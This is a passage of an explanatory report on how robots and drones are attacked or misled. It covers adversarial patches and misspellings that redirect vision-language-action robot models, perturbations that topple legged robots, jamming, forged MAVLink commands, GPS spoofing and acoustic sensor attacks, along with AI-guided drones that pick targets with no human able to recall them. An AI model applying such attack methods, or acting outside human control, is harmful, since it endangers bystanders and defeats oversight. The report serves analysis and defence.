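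Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous. In another experiment in the same review, attackers removed about 90% of a target obstacle from the LiDAR data 92.7% of the time, and they could hide moving pedestrians. Comparing LiDAR with a camera is a common defence, but the same researchers also caused a system that combined the two to miss objects on a closed test track. The researchers were studying vehicles, but Surve and colleagues expect humanoids with similar sensors to have the same weakness. This is plausible, though a walking robot moves more slowly and has more time to correct a mistake.

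False readings about a robot's own body can make it fall. The four-legged robot ANYmal walks using a neural network that turns the estimated tilt of its body, its joint positions and a speed command into leg movements. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a demanding underground contest. They trained a second network to produce sequences of small errors in the tilt estimate and the speed command, rewarding it when the robot failed.

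Surve and colleagues kept the errors within a range that robots meet in the field, and the robot still lost its balance on flat ground. The ANYmal C model fell in 87% of trials. Random tests would probably miss these sequences of errors, because each error is harmless alone and the danger comes from their order and timing. A two-legged robot has less support than a four-legged one, so it may be easier to topple.

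Shi and colleagues were looking for weaknesses before deployment, so they did not have to break into the robot. A real attacker would first need a way to alter the tilt estimate, for instance through middleware that accepts messages from any program. Interfering with the motion sensor from outside, as researchers have done to drones with sound, might also work, but it would give much less precise control over the sequence of changes.

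Retraining on the attacks made the controllers more robust, but a simple simulation showed the limits of this. The attacking network first learned to knock over a walking robot by pushing it forwards, backwards and to one side. The researchers retrained the robot to resist those pushes, then let a new attacker push it to both sides. The new attacker knocked the robot over mainly by pushing it in the sideways direction that the retraining had left out. Training on too many attacks also makes the robot overcautious.

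### Failures without an attacker

VLAs also fail when nobody interferes with them. Yang and colleagues repeated their simulated tasks with random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects on the desk. Even without the adversarial ball, these changes reduced Pi0's success rate from 77% to 36% and RDT's from 60% to 33%. Pi0's drop of about 41 percentage points was almost exactly as large as the one the ball had caused without these changes.

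When the researchers added the ball to the cluttered scenes, both models succeeded only about 2% of the time. Pi0's success rate fell by 34 points, compared with 40 on the tidy desk, but the ball ruined 95% of the tasks Pi0 would otherwise have completed, up from 52%. Difficult conditions seem to make a deliberate attack more effective.

A high rate of ordinary failure does make some attacks look stronger than they are. Suppose a robot fails at a rate *p* with a harmless object in view and *q* with the adversarial one. If the attack never turns a failure into a success, the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins is

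(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

DURA made OpenVLA fail 86% of the time when the attacker saw only the model's actions, while an ordinary picture made it fail 39.5% of the time. The attack therefore ruined (0.86 − 0.395) / 0.605, or about 77%, of the tasks that the robot would have completed with the ordinary picture. Han and colleagues also adapted an older method to work from actions alone. It produced failures 42.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% with no patch. By the same formula, it ruined only about 5% of the tasks, so it did little better than an ordinary picture.

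The steering results are much harder to dismiss as accidental failures. A clumsy robot may drop a bowl, but it will seldom put it on the plate that an attacker chose. Better models may be easier to steer this way because they can finish the attacker's task. A rough estimate based on suite-by-suite results from Puthumanaillam and colleagues is that misspellings would redirect OpenVLA in 43% to 64% of cases and the more capable π0.5 in 84% to 90%. The estimate covers all the cases they considered, including those in which the model could not do both tasks. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how often a model that could do one task could also do the other. Capability isn't the only factor, since the most resistant of the nine models, VLA-0, was also one of the most reliable.

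An attacker can also choose when to strike and use the same pattern against every robot that runs the same model, whereas accidents caused by bad lighting are more likely to be scattered across a fleet. An attack would be easier to notice in a factory, which can make its robots reliable by keeping the lights, cameras and layout constant. A sudden run of failures there would lead staff to look for the cause. In a cluttered home, the owner would probably blame the robot and leave the ball on the table.

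## How are drones hijacked, misled or cut off?

A drone in flight depends on commands from its pilot and, usually, timing signals from satellites. Soldiers in Ukraine routinely jam or spoof these signals, mostly to make drones miss their targets. Taking full control of someone else's drone is harder, and most of the evidence that it can be done comes from laboratories.

### Jamming the control link

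A jammer sends noise on the frequency the pilot is using. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the strength of the noise relative to the commands is

(jammer's power / pilot's power) × (pilot's distance / jammer's distance)².

A drone is easiest to jam near its target, where the defender is close and the pilot is far away. If the pilot is two kilometres from the drone, the defender's jammer is 500 metres from it and both transmit at the same power, the noise arrives 16 times as strong as the commands.

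Frequency hopping makes jamming harder. The controller and the drone jump between frequencies in an agreed order, and a jammer that cannot follow them has to spread its power over every frequency they might use. Spread over 50 channels, the noise in the example would be only about a third as strong as the commands. The defender can respond with a stronger jammer. Hopping doesn't keep messages secret. *A Passive Software-Radio Ground Station for 433 MHz UAV Telemetry* (2026) describes a receiver that decoded a drone's status reports from a hopping link without transmitting anything.

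How a drone responds to jamming depends on its software. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer, call sign Secret, whose unit jams Russian drones. Some drones fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. If a drone turns back, the unit can keep it circling by switching the jammer on and off until the drone runs out of fuel.

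Secret says his unit has also imitated Russian pilots in combat. For a time, a forged command to reconnect made drones drop their real connection, fail to make a new one and fall to the ground, but it did not let the unit fly them. Secret also showed the reporters maps on which Russian drones avoided his position after the jammer arrived. Such detours shorten a drone's reach, at least until the other side adapts.

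### Forged commands and MAVLink

To steer a drone, an attacker has to send commands it accepts. PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, exchange commands and readings with the ground in a message format called MAVLink. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of flaws in both autopilots, notes that operators use MAVLink to set a drone's home position and its geofence, the boundary it must not cross. A forged message could therefore change where a drone goes when it returns home.

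The first version of MAVLink has no encryption and no check on who sent a message. The second version offers signing, in which the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) points out that signing leaves the message readable and that all devices on the network must share one key. Someone who extracted the key from a captured drone could forge messages to the others.

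Message signing is optional in ArduPilot, and operators often leave it off, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). Without it, someone within radio range could redirect the drone while imitating the routine messages that make its connection look normal. The paper analyzes ArduPilot's design and leaves simulations for later work, so it gives no success rate for this attack.

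In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory, *ICSA-26-090-02*, on the same weakness in PX4. Without message signing, anyone who can reach a drone's MAVLink connection can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on its computer. The matching entry in a vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), listed no known attacks. PX4 already supported signing, and its developers recommend it on every link except USB, but they leave it to drone makers and operators to switch it on.

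Signing messages does not help once an attacker controls a drone that has the key. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on using one infected drone to attack its ground station and the rest of its fleet, which already trust it.

A correctly signed message can also be harmful. The US military research agency DARPA ran a programme, HACMS, to build more reliable software for drones and other machines. It led to SMACCMPilot, an autopilot that accepts only authenticated, correctly formed commands, though few drones use it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that SMACCMPilot will still carry out a harmful command if the message format allows it.

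### Flaws in consumer drones

DJI had about 94% of the consumer drone market in 2021, so a flaw in its software can affect more hobbyists than a flaw in any other maker's. Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, tested three DJI models and later repeated their findings on a fourth. They sent the drones large numbers of partly random messages, a method called fuzzing, and watched for crashes and unexpected changes in DJI's phone app. They also studied the software by hand, and found 16 vulnerabilities in all. Some gave root access, and others let a user change the drone's serial number, which hides who owns it.

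Researchers found 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the pilot's phone, and the researchers showed that this could crash a drone in mid-flight. The attacker would first have to take over the phone, so a radio alone would not be enough. DJI fixed all 16, although Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023) originally stated that the company had only taken steps towards fixing them. The university corrected this the next day.

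DJI says it encrypts the main link between the controller and the drone, which should make commands much harder to forge than over unsigned MAVLink. In June 2026, DJI published the results of a security test it had commissioned from the American firm OnDefend. Over about five months, OnDefend examined the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a business model, and found nothing above low risk. It bought the consumer drones in shops without telling DJI, so DJI could not have prepared special ones. sUAS News' *Independent assessment clears DJI drones of critical national security risks* (2026) reports that the radio link fully resisted replayed commands, injected commands and jamming. The jamming result can apply only to the power levels OnDefend used, because enough noise will drown out any radio.

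Two months later, three records described flaws that bypass the main link. *CVE-2026-77812* and *CVE-2026-78306* are from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and *CVE-2026-78251* is from INCIBE (2026).

| Record | Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-77812 | The drone and DJI's app exchange the drone's Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth without encryption | Join the drone's network after overhearing one normal connection |
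| CVE-2026-78306 | The drone accepts settings over Bluetooth without checking who sent them | Replace the Wi-Fi password, or disrupt the pilot's control and video in flight |
| CVE-2026-78251 | Several models share one built-in login | Fill the storage so that the drone cannot record its flights |

The two Bluetooth flaws affect the same 16 models. According to NVD, an attacker who joined a drone's Wi-Fi might be able to reach its flight controls, but neither record describes anyone flying a drone this way. The attacker has to be nearby, and a drone soon flies out of Bluetooth range. The Wi-Fi password, however, stays the same until the owner resets it, so someone who intercepted it at one take-off could use it at a later one.

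The Air 3S is one of the 16 models. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026), which credits Abdelrahman Yousef and Jordan Samhi with finding the password flaw, lists every Air 3S version up to 01.00.1400 as affected. OnDefend had finished testing in March, so it almost certainly examined a vulnerable drone. Some of its ten low-risk findings concerned wireless security, so it may have noticed part of the problem, but Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

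Owners need new firmware to fix the flaws, but it is unclear whether DJI has released it. In November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78306* listed no fixed version and no recorded attacks, though it states that a lack of records does not prove safety.

Older and cheaper drones can have weaker protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-1743* (2026) describes a flaw in four older DJI models that lets an attacker record the pairing between a drone and its controller and replay it later. The attack is difficult, and DJI did not respond to the report. Researchers have found unencrypted commands and exposed video in drones from the budget brand Holy Stone, according to *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026).

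### Broadcasts that identify a drone

DJI drones broadcast a signal called DroneID, which gives the positions of the drone, its take-off point and its pilot. DJI intended it for police and for sites such as airports, and sold them a special receiver. In April 2022, the company told The Verge that the signal was encrypted. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) recounts how Kevin Finisterre, who later helped discover UniPwn, showed that it was not encrypted.

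Schiller and colleagues built their own DroneID receiver from a laptop and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that a computer controls. Drones sent the signal every 0.64 seconds, and the receiver decoded about 37% of the broadcasts, so it got a new position roughly every 1.7 seconds. It worked only within about ten metres, but the team had not tried to extend its range. A single broadcast is enough to locate the pilot, which could be dangerous for someone flying a drone in a war. The signal is also unreliable evidence for the police, because the team managed to make a drone report a false pilot location.

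The United States now requires drones to broadcast a similar signal, Remote ID, which includes the drone's identity, position and speed, and its control station's location. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) points out that anyone can fake this signal. Many small drones can't detect other aircraft themselves, so they may use Remote ID to avoid collisions, and a false broadcast could make them swerve around a drone that isn't there.

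*TBRD* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate the broadcasts. The drone attaches a code to each message and reveals the key for that code shortly afterwards, so an observer who has kept the message can check it. A forger could not have produced the right code in time, because the key was still secret when the message went out. Signing a message took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for an ordinary digital signature. The researchers tested the system against false messages only in a simulated swarm of four drones.

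Even a perfect signature would show only which drone sent a position. If someone had fed false signals to the drone's satellite receiver, the drone would sign the wrong position.

### How false satellite signals move a drone

A satellite receiver measures how long each signal takes to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. An error of a millionth of a second therefore changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

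The receiver's own clock is never exact, and its error affects every measurement equally. For each satellite *i*,

*c* × *t*ᵢ = ‖*x* − *s*ᵢ‖ + *c* × *b*,

where *c* is the speed of light, *t*ᵢ the measured delay, *s*ᵢ the satellite's position, *x* the drone's position and *b* the clock error. The drone's position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs at least four satellites. If every signal arrived one microsecond late, the receiver would attribute the delay to its clock and still calculate the right position. A spoofer therefore has to imitate several satellites and change the delays between them consistently.

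A careful spoofer begins with signals that match the real ones and makes them slightly stronger, so the receiver follows them without a noticeable jump. The spoofer then gradually changes the signals' delays. If the calculated position drifts east at one metre a second, the autopilot steers west to compensate. After five minutes the drone is 300 metres west of its route, although its software shows it on course.

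False satellite navigation signals can steer real consumer drones. *Tractor Beam*, an experiment cited in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), used signals that adapted to the drone's behaviour, with the aim of leading unwanted drones away safely. The attacker can control where the drone goes but not its camera, data or other commands.

Jamming satellite signals is simpler than spoofing them. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming made 46 drones fall, causing HK$1 million in damage. Spoofing, or sending false GPS signals, has also disrupted US border-protection drones near Mexico, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*.

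### Stray drones in the Baltic states

The most serious recent cases involve Ukrainian drones on their way to Russia. In May 2026, one hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, and a senior Latvian official resigned. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who blamed Russian spoofing. In October, another crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside. *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Ukraine apologised and said Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone.

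Estonia has published the fullest count of incursions. Ukrainian drones entered its airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six fell on its territory, one of which hit a power station's chimney (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). The incursions continued into November, when at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night and NATO scrambled jets (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

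The cause of each case is uncertain. Ukraine has an obvious reason to blame Russia, and Estonia's defence minister said human or technical errors in setting the routes were also possible causes. Even if Russian interference was responsible, it's unclear from the crashes whether Russia steered the drones there or only made them lose their way. Examining the wreckage may not settle this, because a drone can be spoofed without malfunctioning.

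Ukraine has a similar problem with its own defences. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, who says that electronic warfare can't shoot these drones down or redirect them, so a drone that misses its target still hits something. Jamming a drone over a city may save a power station but cause the drone to hit a block of flats instead.

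### Checking satellites against other sensors

An autopilot can check its satellite position against the position it calculates from its motion sensors, which false radio signals do not affect. But it calculates that second position by adding up measured accelerations, so a small constant error *e* in the acceleration puts the position out by ½ × *e* × *t*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it out by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. A spoofer who shifts the satellite position gradually enough can hide the shift within this error.

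*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) describes a way to defeat the comparison more directly. A device attached to the drone measures its motion and adjusts the false position to match, which keeps the difference too small to raise an alarm. The attacker first has to attach the device, which makes the method less practical. The researchers also sent false positions straight to the flight controller instead of imitating satellite signals over the air.

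Drones in a swarm can also check for spoofing by comparing their positions with each other. But if a spoofer shifts all the reported positions by the same amount, the distances between them stay correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* treats this as a structural blind spot. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes testing which direction the signals come from. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches neighbouring drones from almost the same direction, while a signal from a nearby ground transmitter reaches them from different directions.

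Authenticated satellite signals would be a more general defence against spoofing, though they wouldn't prevent jamming. The *Survey of Security Challenges* rates them as effective against all types of spoofing and easy for a drone to process, but few civilian users have access to them.

### Sound against the gyroscope

Sound can destabilise a drone because its gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating structure. Rotation pushes the structure sideways, and sound at the structure's resonant frequency can do the same, so the gyroscope registers rotation when the drone is level. The flight controller then tilts the drone while trying to correct for this false reading.

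In the first published demonstration, researchers crashed a drone they had built by playing a sound at its sensor's resonant frequency. These frequencies are usually too high for people to hear, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). A sound exactly at the resonant frequency makes the sensor's readings swing between positive and negative. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that a slightly different frequency produces a slower false signal, whose frequency is the difference between the sound's frequency and that of the sensor's own vibration. In principle, an attacker could use this slower signal to do more than make the drone fall. Sound weakens with the square of the distance, so the loudspeaker would have to be close or extremely powerful.

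Later researchers worked on keeping the drone in the air. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* lists PID-Piper, a 2021 recovery method that runs a second, trained controller beside the normal one and switches to it during an attack.

*Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb a different gyroscope, the one that steadies a drone's camera. This can make tracking software follow the wrong object. Foam or metal fabric around the sensor reduces the effect but adds weight and cost, and a strong enough sound may still get through. The software can also compare the gyroscope's readings with the motion visible in the video and limit how fast the camera turns when the two don't match. This defense made the attack succeed less often.

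### Flying by cable or by camera

Some military drones are now controlled through a fibre-optic cable that they unreel behind them. The cable carries commands one way and video the other, so there is no radio control signal to jam. Cable-controlled drones have risen from about a fifth to 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Russia has also recently increased its use of cable-controlled Molniya drones, which fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

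The cable limits how far a drone can fly, though the limit is rising. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found reels of up to 100 kilometres on sale in Russia, but this doesn't show that a drone has flown that far. The cable can also break. Chapple, in *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, describes a fence-like device that Ukraine uses to snag and cut it.

Long-range drones can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has fitted this system to some of its Geran attack drones, using Google map imagery. The camera has to see recognisable ground. Beskrestnov has warned that Ukraine may have to switch off road lights if such drones attack in large numbers at night. Stanovych (2026) adds in *Russia's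 newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would work in the dark.

Two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Shahed drones, the family that includes the Geran, when they rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still strike the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. To mislead a drone that needs neither a pilot nor satellites, a defender has to deceive its camera or the software that interprets the images.

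## What can go wrong when a drone steers and picks targets itself?

Jamming is most effective near a drone's target, which is also where the pilot most needs a clear picture. Russian units use portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If onboard software can steer the drone for those 11 seconds, jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack.

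Software also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and the link between pilot and drone can lag by two or three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves 36 to 53 metres. A fibre-optic cable defeats jamming too, but it adds weight. In another CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) finds that onboard software protects the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, from jamming about as well as a cable would, without reducing its range or explosive load.

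### Finding the way, following a target, choosing a target

The label "AI drone" covers machines with very different abilities. Some, including certain Russian Geran drones, match the ground to stored images only to navigate. Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated this way in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons. The image-matching unit in Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Ukraine's long-range drones use visual navigation on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, though a person still flies the best-known model, the Lyutyi, for most of its final approach.

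Lock-on software follows a target that a person has chosen. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a lock-on module for $50 to $100. The Molniya has a simpler version. Bondar describes it as following a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank, a bus or anything else. Lock-on was still the normal use of AI in June 2026. Valle (2026) reported that month, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that people flew the drones by hand and neural networks steered the last stretch.

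Target selection goes further, because the software chooses what to attack. The US Department of Defense calls a machine an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most drones in Ukraine do not meet that definition. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current stage "task-level autonomy". Some newer models come closer. Ukrainian soldiers say the Bumblebee, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick one target out of a whole base and attack it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

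### Does autonomy make drones more accurate?

The best evidence that autonomy makes drone attacks more effective concerns lock-on, in which software flies the final approach. CSIS's interviewees said that 10% to 20% of ordinary drone strikes succeed, compared with 70% to 80% with lock-on. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker needs an average of 6.7 ordinary drones per hit, but only 1.3 with lock-on. This roughly fits another claim in the study, that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

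Many of the interviewees make or use these systems, so they have reasons to rate them highly. Highly skilled pilots have less to gain from the systems because they already succeed 30% to 50% of the time without help. A hit means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

Even a smaller improvement could spare bystanders. Raising the share of drones that reach their target from 15% to 75% would cut the number that come down somewhere else from 85 to 25 in every 100. Ukraine evidently believed in the improvement, because it began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance.

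These figures measure whether a drone reaches the object its pilot chose, not whether software chooses the right object.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a site such as a gas station, where its software picked the final target, for instance a propane tank. The roughly six drones in the group had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted a radio signal. Each had a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

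This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral, but some of it is physical. Reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, although the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The attack also fits a warning that *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) relayed three days earlier from the Ukrainian commentator "Flash", who said Russia was using large numbers of autonomous Molniyas there.

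The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites specialists who say operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. If the operators chose to send an armed drone to a gas station, better target recognition would not have protected the people there.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar describes a possible earlier case. In May 2025, seven V2U attack drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But an operator could have directed that attack, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained mobile modems. Only those intercepted in October and November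 had none.

Ukraine may have done the same thing first. In *Ukraine*, an article on the Swiss site Watson, Toggweiler reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier. Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, but Meduza knew of no resulting deaths there.

Other claims of autonomy are weaker. A Ukrainian general says that one version of the Shahed drone finds targets by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. After taking apart a Shahed with an Nvidia computer, Ukraine's military intelligence service believed the computer could recognise targets, UNITED24 Media reported. A powerful chip shows only that the drone could run such software. Video can also mislead. The Russian maker ZALA credited its Lancet drone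 with hitting a fast naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way.

### Decoys and unfamiliar objects

Target-recognition software scans the camera image for objects, classifies each one and tracks it. Both armies try to fool it with inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for this software, but also says AI spots decoys that deceive people. These claims could both be true, because a model may detect a detail that a tired soldier misses, until the enemy improves the decoy and the developers have to retrain the model. CSIS gives no detection rate for either claim.

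With lock-on, a decoy has to fool the pilot, but when software chooses the target, the decoy only has to fool the software and might not look like a tank to a person at all. The printed patches that made robot arms fail in laboratory tests could pass for ordinary pictures.

Fog, snow, darkness, dense buildings and limited training data also cause errors. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips. One of them, ZIR, trained its recogniser on publicly available data to identify infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars, among other things. These categories don't distinguish a civilian car carrying soldiers from one carrying a family, or a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting.

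ZIR's software locks on to a target from a kilometre away and hits within about 90 centimetres of it. This measures how accurately the drone steers, and a drone can hit the wrong car just as accurately. CSIS doesn't report how often the software misidentifies targets.

Recognition software also needs time to be updated for new equipment. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new aircraft type. Developers of image-recognition software probably face a similar delay, during which their software may ignore the new object or mistake it for something else.

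Six or seven V2U drones can fly together without radio, and Bondar suspects they recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. If she is right, an outsider could confuse the group by copying the markings.

### Why most alerts can be false

A recogniser can classify 95% of objects correctly and still raise mostly false alerts, because real targets are rare. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets and 9,900 are other things, such as cars, sheds and tractors. A recogniser that flags 95% of the targets and 5% of everything else raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 16% of its 590 alerts are correct.

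The general formula for the share of correct alerts is

*b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*],

where *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets the software catches and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags. Catching every target would raise the result only from 16% to 17%. To make half the alerts correct, the developers would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 1%, and to make nine in ten correct, to about 0.1%.

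The table uses invented but plausible rates. At these rates, a drone that attacked the first object it flagged would strike after examining about 17 objects on average, and 84% of the time it would hit something that was not a target. A person can greatly reduce that error rate by checking each alert or by sending the drone somewhere with more targets.

| Situation, for 10,000 objects | Real targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are right |
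|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Careful operator, who approves 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Hurried operator, who approves 95% of true alerts and 80% of false ones | 90 | 396 | 19% |
| Software alone, where 1 in 4 objects is a target | 2,375 | 375 | 86% |

The last row shows why the same software could do well against a column of tanks and terribly in a town. For the same reason, a success rate from the front line is weak evidence of how a drone would behave over a city.

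Mistakes may not deter an army with enough cheap drones. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that large numbers of drones would make up for even a 25% error rate. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. If a quarter of that number attacked the wrong object, 550 drones would explode in the wrong place in a month.

### When a person's approval means little

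The careful operator in the table makes mistakes independently of the software, but in practice the same decoy may fool both, especially since many cheap drones still send low-resolution analogue video. An operator who can't see more than the software does has little basis for overruling it.

When a person checks targets, time matters as much as eyesight. Checking 590 alerts takes more than three hours at 20 seconds each, but about 20 minutes at two seconds each. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite a 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on what happens when AI speeds up target selection. People receive more recommendations and have less time to check each one. They may also trust the software over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. In the extreme case, the operator presses the confirm button without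 really assessing the target, and the weapon works much like an autonomous one even though a person formally makes the final decision.

When a drone loses its link to the operator, no one can check its decisions. Ukrainian soldiers say that people still make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA*. But an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment explained in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* that Ukrainian drones can finish a mission after jamming cuts them off from the operator. Both can be true if the pilot chose the target before losing contact. If the link fails earlier, the drone has to abandon the attack or choose a target itself, and an army under heavy jamming will be tempted to let it choose. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026),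 in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

### What the enemy learns from a captured drone

When a drone fails to explode, the other side gets a copy of its software. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted and its object-recognition code was still readable. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone used for navigation and see what kinds of target it had learned to attack.

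Someone with a working copy of the model can privately test camouflage and decoys on it until something works. In the simulated attacks on robot arms, adversarial patches caused more failures when the attackers had the model's weights than when they saw only its actions. A decoy that works on one captured drone should also work on others that run the same version, at least until the maker updates them.

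CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. One popular targeting system, the VGI-9, also requires a PIN before each mission. But a drone that attacks without contact with its operator has to decrypt its own model in flight, so a skilled examiner may be able to recover the key from an intact one. Encryption also hides evidence. If Russia had used encryption in Zaporizhzhia, investigators would have found it much harder to establish what the drone was looking for.

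### No way to call it back

After locking on with the VGI-9, a pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts. If a Molniya drone loses its link, it continues the attack, and the pilot can't intervene if a bus pulls up beside the target or the targeted soldiers raise their hands.

How long a drone is beyond recall depends on how much of the flight the software controls. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from one kilometre away is beyond recall for at most 36 seconds. A V2U without a modem is beyond recall from launch, and at the same speed it would take 24 to 36 minutes to cover its estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. In half an hour, civilian traffic can replace a military convoy on a road.

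A receiver for recall orders would reduce this danger, but the enemy could jam it to block a recall or forge an order to send the drones home. Early V2Us had a modem, which Russia's engineers later removed, so they seem to have considered resistance to jamming more important than an operator's ability to stop the drone.

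## What misuse is open to the owner or operator?

The pilot of an ordinary consumer drone can usually turn it round at any moment, whereas nobody can call back an attack drone that has no modem. The pilot's control protects people only if the pilot wants it to. Someone who flies drugs into a prison owns the drone, knows its password and uses it much as its maker intended.

Passwords, encryption and message signing don't stop an owner or operator from misusing a robot or drone, because they only keep strangers out and don't check what a command is for. Better security can even help the misuser, because a radio link that resists hackers also makes it harder for a prison officer to take over the drone and land it outside the wall.

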